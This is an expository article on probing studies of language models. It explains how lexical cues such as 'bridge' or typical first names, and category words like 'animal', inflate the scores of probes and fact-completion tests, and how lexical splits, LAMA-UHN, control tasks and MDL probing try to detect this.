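# Word cues and internal knowledge in probing studies of language models

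## What a probe shows and how a word can give the answer away

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns a text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it predicts the next piece of text. To probe it, a researcher runs a set of sentences through the model, records some of the numbers, and labels each sentence with a property of interest, such as the tense of its verb or the relation between two places it mentions. The researcher then trains a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict the label from the recorded numbers alone. When the probe does well on new sentences, people tend to conclude that the model represents the property, or even knows something.

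Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing back to about 2015 and lists different conclusions researchers have drawn from a high score: that the model's internal numbers are of good quality, that the information in them is readable, that one can extract it, and sometimes even that the score explains how the model does its job. Belinkov notes that these terms often appear without precise definitions. A probe can also get a label right from a single word, because some words tend to occur with certain labels and the model's internal numbers preserve the words.

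### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The cuts can fall in odd places. For example, "northeastern" becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). The model first looks up each input token in a table that holds one vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each of the about 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

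Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. In the lowest layers the activation reflects little more than the token itself, but in higher layers it also reflects the context, so "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that when the model is about to predict a verb, a head may put a high weight on the verb's subject, even if the subject is far back in the sentence. In models like GPT-3, which has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, information flows only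 from left to right. The activation at the last token can therefore hold traces of everything before it, and a probe that reads only that position may have access to a word from twenty tokens earlier.

### How researchers train and score a probe

In the notation of Belinkov's review, the original model *f* turns an input *x* into activations, written *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* for layer *l*. The probe *g* maps those activations to a property *z*, and a probing dataset supplies inputs with their correct values of *z*. The original model is frozen, so training changes only the numbers in the probe.

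The simplest probe is linear. Write *h* for an activation with *d* entries. The probe computes a score

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

and predicts "yes" if *s* is above zero. Training means adjusting the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the predictions fit the labels of the training examples as well as possible. To choose among several relations, the probe has one set of weights per relation, and the relation with the highest score wins. Since a linear probe can only weight and sum, it has little room to work out a complicated property by itself, which is a large part of its appeal.

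The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in its training. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate: if 90% of the labels are "yes", a probe that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 90%. AUC avoids this particular problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 however lopsided the labels are. When the property is a number, such as a latitude or a year, the usual measure is

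$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the prediction for example *i* and $\bar{z}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0.

These numbers mean little without something to compare them to. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on how well one could do by always guessing the most common label, by probing a version of the model with random weights, or by training the same probe on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. The score also belongs to a particular combination of model, layer, property and dataset. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions. It gives the example of a small model trained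 on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% with the same model and board when the researchers changed only the definition of the property, labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

### Why the words are still there

A probe takes a network's internal activations as input, not the text itself. Individual words can still skew its results, because the activations retain information about the wording as well as the meaning.

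Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for essentially all settings of a model's parameters, two different texts give different activations at the last token. In outline, the proof treats the distance between the two texts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct a setting of the parameters that gives the two texts different activations. Random initialisation misses the thin set with probability one, and ordinary training never moves the parameters into it. They also compared about five billion pairs of real texts and found no two with the same activation. Given the activations at every position in GPT-2 Small, their algorithm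 recovered all the test prompts exactly by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the activation matched. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says of the inverse that "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently".

If the activations determine the text, they contain exactly as much information about the relation as the text does. This holds at every layer, even in an untrained network with random weights. The phrase "the activations contain information about the relation" is therefore almost empty. A probe can measure how easily a simple rule extracts that information.

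Word identity is fairly easy to recover from a model's activations, though more so at some layers than others. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the token behind each activation in several model families. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and then somewhat higher before a final drop. In a separate test, the researchers compared a sentence with a paraphrase of it and with a third sentence that shared many of its words but differed in meaning. At all depths, the shared words sometimes made the first sentence's representation more similar to the third's than to the paraphrase's, although this happened less often in the later layers.

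Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to recover neighbouring tokens, up to three positions back, and found an exception. At the last token of a name or of a word in several pieces, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes stopped recovering the current and preceding tokens within the first few layers, possibly because the model had replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole. This is evidence that wording gives way to meaning, but a probe could still use word cues. Identifying the exact token out of 32,000 is hard, while predicting a label takes much less information, perhaps only a rough signal that the sentence had something to do with bridges.

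### The "bridge" example

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In their best-known example, a network recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relies on the grass. They also trained a network on a toy task, telling stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to use the position instead of the shape, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved around.

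A lexical cue is a word or token that predicts the label without settling whether the property holds. Popovič and Färber (2026) found an example in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* when they probed for the relation "crosses", which links a structure to the river or road it spans. Some of their probe's evidence came from the word "crosses", which states the relation, and some came from the word "bridge", which only tends to appear nearby.

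A rule that only checks for the word "bridge" can score well. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences, of which 50 express "crosses" and 50 express another relation, say "designed by". The word "bridge" occurs in 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. A rule that answers "crosses" when a sentence contains "bridge" and "designed by" otherwise gets 45 right in each group. Its accuracy is 90% and its AUC is 0.90, although it involves no understanding of who designed or crossed what.

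The shortcut would also work on held-out sentences. If we set aside 20 of the 100 sentences at random, "bridge" will go with "crosses" in those 20 about as often as in the other 80, so the shortcut will score 90% on average there too. A random split tests whether what the probe learned carries over to more sentences from the same source, and the shortcut does. Collecting ten thousand sentences in the same way would only measure the 90% more precisely.

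A test does catch this rule if the word is equally common in both groups, so that it no longer predicts the label. If "bridge" occurs in 25 of the 50 test sentences in each group, the rule gets 25 right among the "crosses" sentences and 25 among the others, which is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. More generally, if the word occurs in *k* sentences of each group, the rule gets *k* + (50 − *k*) = 50 of the 100 right for any *k*.

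Another check is to look at the ten exceptions in the original data. Five are about viaducts or ferries and express "crosses" without the word "bridge", and the other five mention a bridge only to name its designer. The shortcut gets all ten wrong, while a probe that tracked the relation but made random mistakes 10% of the time would get about nine right, even though both score 90% on the whole dataset.

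Testing the old probe on the balanced sentences shows whether it relied on "bridge". A new probe trained on them can show whether the activations contain other information that a probe can use, but a good score for the new probe does not show that the old one did not rely on "bridge". Balancing "bridge" also does not balance "river", "strait" or "span", each of which may be a cue.

A probe can legitimately depend on a word. In "the viaduct crosses the valley", the word "crosses" is the evidence for the relation, and a human reader would rely on it too. It isn't infallible, since the word has a different meaning when a farmer crosses two breeds of cattle. But a probe that relies on "crosses" is mostly responding to what the sentence asserts, whereas a probe that relies on "bridge" is responding to a word that often appears with the relation. A check that cannot distinguish these cases will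 reject good probes along with bad ones.

### What might explain a good score

If a probe for "crosses" scores well, people hope it is because the model computed the relation. In that case, the model's layers combined the words into a representation of one thing crossing another, however the sentence is phrased, and the probe detects that representation. Alternatively, the activations may only carry words that hint at the answer, such as "bridge", and the probe picks up on those. Or the probe may have learned the task from its own labelled training data, either by memorising which answers go with which words or by constructing the property from information that the model had never combined. Researchers gauge memorisation with control tasks, which assign random labels to words.

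A probe can build so much by itself that it scores almost perfectly on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world described by two hidden numbers, scrambled those numbers through random wave functions, and fed the result into a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the hidden numbers with an *R²* close to 1, as well as it did from a trained network. The difference showed only when they reversed the prediction and used the hidden numbers to predict the activations. The hidden numbers accounted for over 99% of the activations in a wide network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random one. This was a simulation, and the real models in the study process images, so it is little evidence of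 how often the problem arises with text.

In practice the explanations overlap. The "bridge" shortcut works only if the activations encode the word and the probe's training labels link it to the relation. A probe trained on lopsided data may also be unreliable because it relies on "bridge" as the easier signal, even though the model has computed the relation correctly.

### Read out, used, known

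Even a probe with no shortcuts supports a narrower claim than people often make. It shows that one can read a property out of the activations, but not how much the property contributes to them. In experiments on speech models reported in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe could identify the speaker from the top layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, yet speaker identity contributed very little when the researchers tried to reconstruct those activations from it and other properties.

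A probe can show that a model's activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (from input to activations) from its use (from activations to output), and a probe tests only formation. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosopher Harding holds that a pattern of activations should carry information about a property, that the system should use that information, and that the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property. Testing for use requires changing the activations and checking how the output responds.

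The claim that the model knows a fact is stronger still, and people disagree about what it requires. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's common standard, under which a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it correctly fills in the blank in "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the question is worded differently. The paper reviews five philosophical definitions of knowledge, including one under which a model that knows a fact must also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Filling in a blank correctly, or a correct probe, falls far short of establishing that.

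A probe trained on sentences that state a relation outright can score 100% without detecting relational knowledge, meaning knowledge the model has beyond what the input words reveal. When a sentence says that the viaduct crosses the valley, a probe that predicts "crosses" may show only that the model parsed the sentence, which it could do without having encountered the viaduct before.

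## Relations guessed from one word: category pairs and personal names

The "bridge" problem is older than the probing of large language models. In the mid-2010s, many researchers worked on classifiers that decide whether one word is a hypernym of another, meaning a broader term for it, as "animal" is for "cat". The only input was a static embedding of each word, with the two vectors either joined end to end or subtracted. Researchers trained the classifiers on pairs labeled yes or no, and the classifiers did well on pairs that were not in the training data.

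Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) asked *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* and concluded that they mostly do not. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, explain the finding with an example of what is called lexical memorisation. If the training data contain (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled "yes", the classifier can learn that "animal" is a typical category word and accept every new pair (x, animal), whatever x is.

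### Why a linear classifier cannot do better

For linear classifiers there is a short proof, which Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, restate from Levy and colleagues. Write *x* and *y* for the vectors of the two words. When the vectors are joined end to end, the classifier's weights fall into a part *u* that applies to *x* and a part *v* that applies to *y*, so the score is

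$$s(x, y) = u \cdot x + v \cdot y + b$$

The first term depends only on the first word and the second only on the second word, so the classifier cannot take into account how the two words relate.

It follows that certain mistakes are unavoidable. Take two true pairs and swap their members:

$$s(\text{cat}, \text{animal}) + s(\text{sofa}, \text{furniture}) = s(\text{sofa}, \text{animal}) + s(\text{cat}, \text{furniture})$$

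The two sides are equal because they add up the same four word scores. If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is above zero, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must score above zero too. More training data cannot change this, and neither can subtracting the vectors, since a weighted difference also splits into one term per word.

The same equation applies to a linear probe on the concatenated activations of two words, but the inputs differ. If the language model's earlier layers have already combined the words, the activation for "animal" may differ between "a sofa is an animal" and "a cat is an animal" in a way the probe can use. A word's static embedding is the same whatever word it is paired with, so a linear classifier on static embeddings can only score each word separately.

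The dataset paper *HyperLex* (2016) gives examples of how guessing from one word affects individual predictions. People rated 2,616 word pairs from 0 to 10 for how far the first word is a type of the second. Two linear regressions, ordinary least squares and ridge regression (which penalises large weights), learned to predict these ratings from static embeddings.

| Pair | People | Least squares | Ridge regression |
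|---|---|---|---|
| mammal, animal | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| plant, animal | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| rib, animal | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| animal, mammal | 1.25 | 6.61 | 4.99 |
| foot, plant | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |

Both regressions score "a plant is a kind of animal" almost as high as "a mammal is a kind of animal". The paper's pairs were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such errors are.

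### Separating the words in training and test

Levy and colleagues proposed a remedy, the lexical split. The researcher divides the vocabulary, rather than dividing the pairs at random, so that no word in the test pairs occurs in any training pair. Learning to answer yes whenever "animal" appears in training then doesn't help, because "animal" doesn't appear in the test.

A lexical split discards a lot of data, since it removes every pair with one word on each side of the divide. Shwartz and colleagues collected 70,679 pairs from WordNet (a dictionary-like database of English) and three other databases, with one true pair for every four false ones. The words in a false pair were related too, but in some other way. Only 28,295 pairs remained after the split, and the training set shrank from 49,475 pairs to 20,335. They also gave the validation set, which is used to tune a classifier's settings,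 a separate vocabulary, because they had noticed that tuning favours memorisation if this set shares words with the training set.

The table below adds HyperLex scores from *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network* (Rei, Gerz and Vulić, 2018). F1 combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the pairs agrees with people's ratings, and a perfect score on either measure is 1.

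| Method | Measure | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on joined word vectors | F1 | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, connecting phrases only | F1 | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET, phrases and word vectors | F1 | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| SLQS, a formula with no training on labelled pairs | F1 | 0.589 | 0.464 |
| Regression on joined word vectors | Rank correlation | 0.539 | 0.399 |
| Best network of Rei and colleagues | Rank correlation | 0.692 | 0.544 |
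| Regression on multiplied Paragram+CF vectors | Rank correlation | 0.386 | 0.439 |

The gap between the columns can't be a measure of memorisation, because methods that have no category words to memorise show a similar gap. SLQS compares how informative the typical contexts of the two words are, and it learns only a couple of settings from the data. It still loses 0.125, slightly more than the 0.109 that the word-vector classifier loses. The phrases-only version of HypeNET, the network that Shwartz and colleagues built, receives only the phrases that connect the two words in Wikipedia, not the words themselves, and it loses 0.101. Shwartz and colleagues attribute this loss to overgeneralisation. The network learned specific phrases on the random split, such as "X is Y published" for magazines, but on the lexical split it relied on "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem".

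Paragram+CF, a set of word vectors adjusted with the help of dictionaries, even scores higher on the lexical split than on the random one. *HyperLex* suggests this is partly because the vectors do particularly well on verbs, and verb pairs make up 26.4% of its lexical test set but 17.3% of its random one. A lexical split changes the mix of words and the amount of training data as well as the overlap between training and test words, and the scores reflect all of these.

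A comparison within the lexical split avoids much of this problem. *HyperLex* compared each regression with a baseline that needs no training and only measures how similar the two vectors are. Almost none of the least-squares regressions beat this baseline on the lexical split, so training on more than a thousand labelled pairs hardly helped them with new words.

Some methods, however, still work well with the lexical split. In the network that Rei and colleagues designed, each word's vector changes how the network processes the other's, and the two vectors are later multiplied together, so the equation above does not apply. On the data of Shwartz and colleagues, the basic version of this network had an F1 of 0.902 with the random split and 0.837 with the lexical one, a much smaller drop than HypeNET's.

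### Recognising a category word that was never in training

Some of this may not be memorisation. Roller and Erk trained a linear classifier on four datasets and checked which words in a large vocabulary lay closest to *v*, the weights for the category word. If the classifier had only memorised a list, the closest words should have come from the training data, but very few did. For one dataset, the closest words were "goods", "lifeform", "item", "equipment" and "herbivore".

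They then compared *v* with vectors for the contexts in which words occur, which one can derive from the same co-occurrence counts as the word vectors. Most of the closest contexts involved phrases like "such as" and "including". People write "animals such as cats", so a word that often comes before "such as" is probably a category word. The classifier had learned this pattern without anyone specifying it. Roller and Erk accept that the classifier cannot judge the relation between two words. They think it detects category words, which would explain why such classifiers kept doing well in other people's experiments.

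If they are right, the lexical split solves only part of the problem. A classifier that was not trained on "vehicle" can still detect from its vector that it is a category word, and will then accept (carrot, vehicle). A better check is to pair the same category words with the wrong members. One of the four datasets comes close to this, since its makers shuffled the 1,385 true pairs to produce the false ones. When every word appears equally often in the true and the false pairs, a linear classifier must give both groups the same average score, for the same reason the two sides of the cat-and-sofa equation are equal.

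Shwartz and colleagues defend the random split on practical grounds. They argue that someone using such a classifier will usually have met at least one of the two words before, and that it is useful to know that "animal" is often a category. This is a good reason to let a dictionary-building tool use that information, but the tool's score still doesn't measure how well it recognises the relation.

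### Fill-in-the-blank tests of facts

The shortcut appeared again when researchers began testing language models on facts about named people and things. These tests examine the word a model predicts for a blank, not its activations, so they are not probes. But they involve the same kind of relation, and one member of a pair can again be enough to guess the other.

The best-known test is LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), which Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A hand-written template turns the fact into a sentence with a blank, "Dante was born in __", and the model gets a point if its most probable word is correct. The largest set of facts in common use covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. The model gets no training for the test, and every answer must be a single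 token. Petroni and colleagues tried the test on BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. They found its results comparable to those of a database extracted automatically from text, and speculated that such models might one day replace such databases.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a quiz contestant. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the contestant correctly says French, but could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian. BERT gave the same two answers. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis, who were all French-speaking actors.

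To find out how much this matters, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names and called what was left LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters:

- The string filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by __". This removed 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those about what something is named after.
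- The name filter applies to seven relations, such as native language and place of birth. It gives BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: __", then does the same with "Marais". If the correct answer is among the top three for either name, the question goes. This removed 63% of the questions about the language a person used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

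The smaller version of BERT answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly, 22.3% after the string filter, and 20.2% after both the string and name filters. The larger version scored 30.6%, 24.6% and 23.0%. These averages give every relation equal weight. Most of the drop came from removing questions that contained their own answers. The name filter lowered the scores by about two more points, though it could affect only seven of the relations.

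A comparison by Poerner and colleagues suggests that the filters did not just delete easier questions, such as those about more famous people. The researchers built a variant of BERT that replaced the name of the person or thing with a single vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This variant's input did not include "Jean" or "Fiat", except in the roughly 6% of questions where no such vector was available. Its score fell only from 29.1% before the filters to 28.2% after them, and it should have fallen further if the deleted questions had been easier in general.

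### Facts that other facts give away

Another weakness of LAMA became important once researchers started to train the prompts. The hand-written templates may not be the best way to get a fact out of a model, so several groups used a separate set of facts to search for better prompts. AutoPrompt, for example, searches for a string of tokens that produces correct answers, even if the string looks odd. For a musician's genre, it found "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further with OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of the prompt with freely adjustable vectors. BERT's accuracy rose from 31.1% with the hand-written prompts to 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

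Had these methods uncovered facts that BERT had known all along? One might think so, because the training facts and the test facts did not overlap, and learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues found that it often does reveal something. They fitted a very simple model, Naive Bayes, to the training facts alone. For a relation *r* and a subject whose name consists of the tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub>, it picks the answer *o* with the highest value of

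$$P(o \mid r) \times P(o \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(o \mid w_n)$$

This method starts from how common an answer is for the relation and adjusts for how often each part of the name appears with that answer. It answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly without training on any sentences. For "member of" it reached 59.6%, apparently because it had learned that an entity with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

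Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes gets it right, or if either of two BERT models does so after training on the same facts. One model started with all its values random, the other with only the input vectors for tokens random. By this definition, 10,546 facts are easy and 23,493 are hard. OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 34 points on the easy facts (75.6% to 41.5%) and by about 9 on the hard ones (33.0% to 24.3%). These controls could not reproduce part of the improvement, but most of it was on facts that could be guessed.

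Two relations show how misleading the overall score can be. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Relation and prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre, hand-written | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Genre, AutoPrompt | 55.3 | 96.1 | 0.3 |
| Genre, OptiPrompt | 63.6 | 92.9 | 24.0 |
| Native language, hand-written | 72.2 | 75.7 | 64.4 |
| Native language, AutoPrompt | 79.7 | 94.0 | 48.9 |
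| Native language, OptiPrompt | 86.8 | 95.7 | 67.6 |

For genre, AutoPrompt raises BERT's score from about zero to more than half because its prompt makes BERT predict "jazz" almost every time, and a little over half of the musicians and bands in the test are listed under jazz. The network with random values throughout scored 55.4% by always predicting "jazz". For native language, AutoPrompt gains 7.5 points overall but loses 15.5 on the hard facts. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that it had drawn more knowledge out of BERT.

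Calling a fact "hard" means only that these particular controls failed to predict it. Zhong and colleagues point out that other methods might predict a hard fact from the training data, and that a model may actually know an easy one. BERT also learned about names from its own enormous training text, so it can guess a native language from a surname that never appeared among the training facts. Its 64.4% score on the hard native-language questions may therefore still come largely from guesses based on names.

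Removing helpful names does not stop common answers from being good guesses either. On the part of LAMA-UHN that Zhong and colleagues used, always giving each relation's most common answer scores 23.8%, while BERT with the hand-written prompts scores 21.8%.

### From BERT to newer models

BERT is now an old model, and these figures are weak evidence of how much current models know. But the question of how a model arrives at a correct answer still applies to newer ones. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) studied it in GPT-2 XL (2019) and two sizes of Llama 2 (2023). All three models continue a text from left to right, so the test sentence stops where the answer should come, as in "Astrid Lindgren was born in".

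To isolate guesses, the researchers invented people. They used a name generator to produce names in several styles and checked that none belonged to an entry in Wikidata, a large public database, so that the models could not have learned facts about these people. The models often gave a firm answer anyway, meaning one that was among the model's top three for at least five different wordings of the question. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the country of citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi", and the smaller Llama 2 gave South Korea for "Ha Songmin". Some firm answers had nothing to do with the name. "Balo Windhair" came out as Canadian because the wording of the sentence tends to produce "Canada" whoever it is about.

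They also rechecked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study where a model stores its knowledge. For 510 of them, the correct answer had a simpler explanation than stored knowledge. In 335 cases the model gave the same answer when a word like "he" or "it" replaced the subject, in 155 it associated the person's name with the answer, and in 20 both were true. The name check was possible for only 205 of the facts, and it flagged 175 of them (85%). A flag shows only that the model could have guessed. Even if the model has stored where a famous Swede comes from, the fact will be flagged because the model also associates the name with Sweden.

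Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing to see whether guessing and remembering look different inside the model. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which makes the answer less probable, then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time to measure how much of the probability came back. When the subject was well known and no shortcut was apparent, restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name had by far the largest effect. With invented names, no position stood out in this way. But when they mixed both kinds of example with unconfident guesses, so that only a third of the answers were likely to come from memory, the average again showed the same peak. A result averaged over correct answers may therefore describe only a minority of them.

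The remembered facts are about well-known subjects and the guesses are about nonexistent ones, so some of the difference may come from how familiar the name is. Blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence, nine layers at a time, cut the probability of remembered answers by up to about 80% but reduced that of name-based guesses only slightly. This is hard to explain, because the guess of Japan for Hirashima Hideyoshi has to come from the name somehow. Perhaps the information gets through in the layers that remain open.

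Studies of more recent models have tested names in other ways, with less clear results. *NameBERT* (2026) used 1,041 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, whose answers are people's names. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) got 33.6% right. Its wrong answers had roughly the same mix of ethnic origins as the correct ones, so it was not simply replacing unfamiliar names with English ones. A model that guesses a Japanese-sounding name when the question is about Japan could produce this result, but the comparison is between totals and can't show what happened on any one question. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced invented names in factual questions with common real ones. Accuracy rose for some models and languages and fell for others, with no consistent pattern.

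### Whether a guess from a name counts as knowledge

One can object that there is nothing wrong with guessing French for Jean Marais. The model learned from text that Jean is a French name, which is a fact about the world and makes the answer more likely to be true. People reason like this all the time. The causal tracing results give the objection some support. With invented names, the activations at the last token of the name still mattered more than they did in ordinary sentences, which Saynova and colleagues take as a sign that the model is using some memorised information.

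The objection is right about what the model knows, but that knowledge is about names. LAMA's results suggested that a model might serve as a database of facts about particular people. A database that lists Daniel Ceccaldi as Italian-speaking is wrong, even if that is a reasonable guess from his name.

Overall accuracy can barely tell the two kinds of knowledge apart. As with the "bridge" shortcut, the difference shows mainly in the exceptions.

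LAMA-UHN is a crude test of whether a model has stored facts about a person or is relying on the name. It removes Jean Marais whether or not the model has stored any facts about him, so the test doesn't count that knowledge. Questions like the one about Ceccaldi, whose name suggests the wrong answer, are more informative because a model that relies on the name will get them wrong.

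## Grammar probes that memorise words

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes for a word's grammatical role do well even on networks that have had no training. A probe's success may therefore not show that a model has learned to take context into account, even though grammatical role often depends on the sentence in a way that facts about people may not. For example, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run".

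They studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The probe assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. The table compares the probe's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a rule that ignores the sentence and gives each word its most common part of speech.

| Method | All training sentences | 1% of them |
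|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 |
| Probe on the best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 |

The rule gets about nine words in ten right, so context matters only for the rest. The untrained network does better than the rule because it mixes each word with its neighbours. The mixing is arbitrary but consistent, so information about the words survives. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe memorises which combinations of words go with which tag. With 1% of the data, the probe has too few combinations to learn from and does worse than the rule.

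To check this, they trained further probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single activation. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained network. The trained networks' lead on parts of speech is therefore unlikely to come from a better record of the surrounding words.

### Random labels as a measure of memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task works as follows:

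1. List the word types in the text. A word type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each type from the 45 real ones, choosing common tags more often. "Cat" may become an adverb and "the" a verb.
3. Give every occurrence of a type the same random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these tags, and test it on new sentences.

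Grammar is no help with this task. The probe has to recognise the word and recall its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang then define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of its word vectors. The table shows results for the first LSTM layer. A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the answer, which let it combine information in ways that a linear probe cannot.

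| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on real tags, but it can also memorise an almost entirely arbitrary dictionary. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain one, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

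The results were worse for a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The random version assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A multilayer probe scored 93.0% on the random version and 92.3% on real grammar.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network, so the second layer seemed to add almost nothing. With random tags, however, they scored 75.7% on the untrained network and only 65.2% on the second layer. Word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe that still does as well there on real tags is probably using something other than word identity.

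Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did. The score on random tags also depends on the activations, which help the probe by encoding the identity of each word. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that works through prompts. The paper reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make this probe the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

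A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a word cue, a limitation that matters more for relations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but a linear probe that predicts "crosses" whenever it detects "bridge" could also achieve it. That probe needs to learn only one word, so it can score well on the real labels and still be very poor at memorising thousands of arbitrary ones. Random labels measure a probe's capacity to memorise, and a shortcut that works across many sentences requires very little of that capacity.

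### Counting the effort instead

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Their measure is the length of the message a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat this until all the labels are sent. Each compressed label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where *p* is the probability the probe assigned to it, so a probe that learns from few examples produces a short message.

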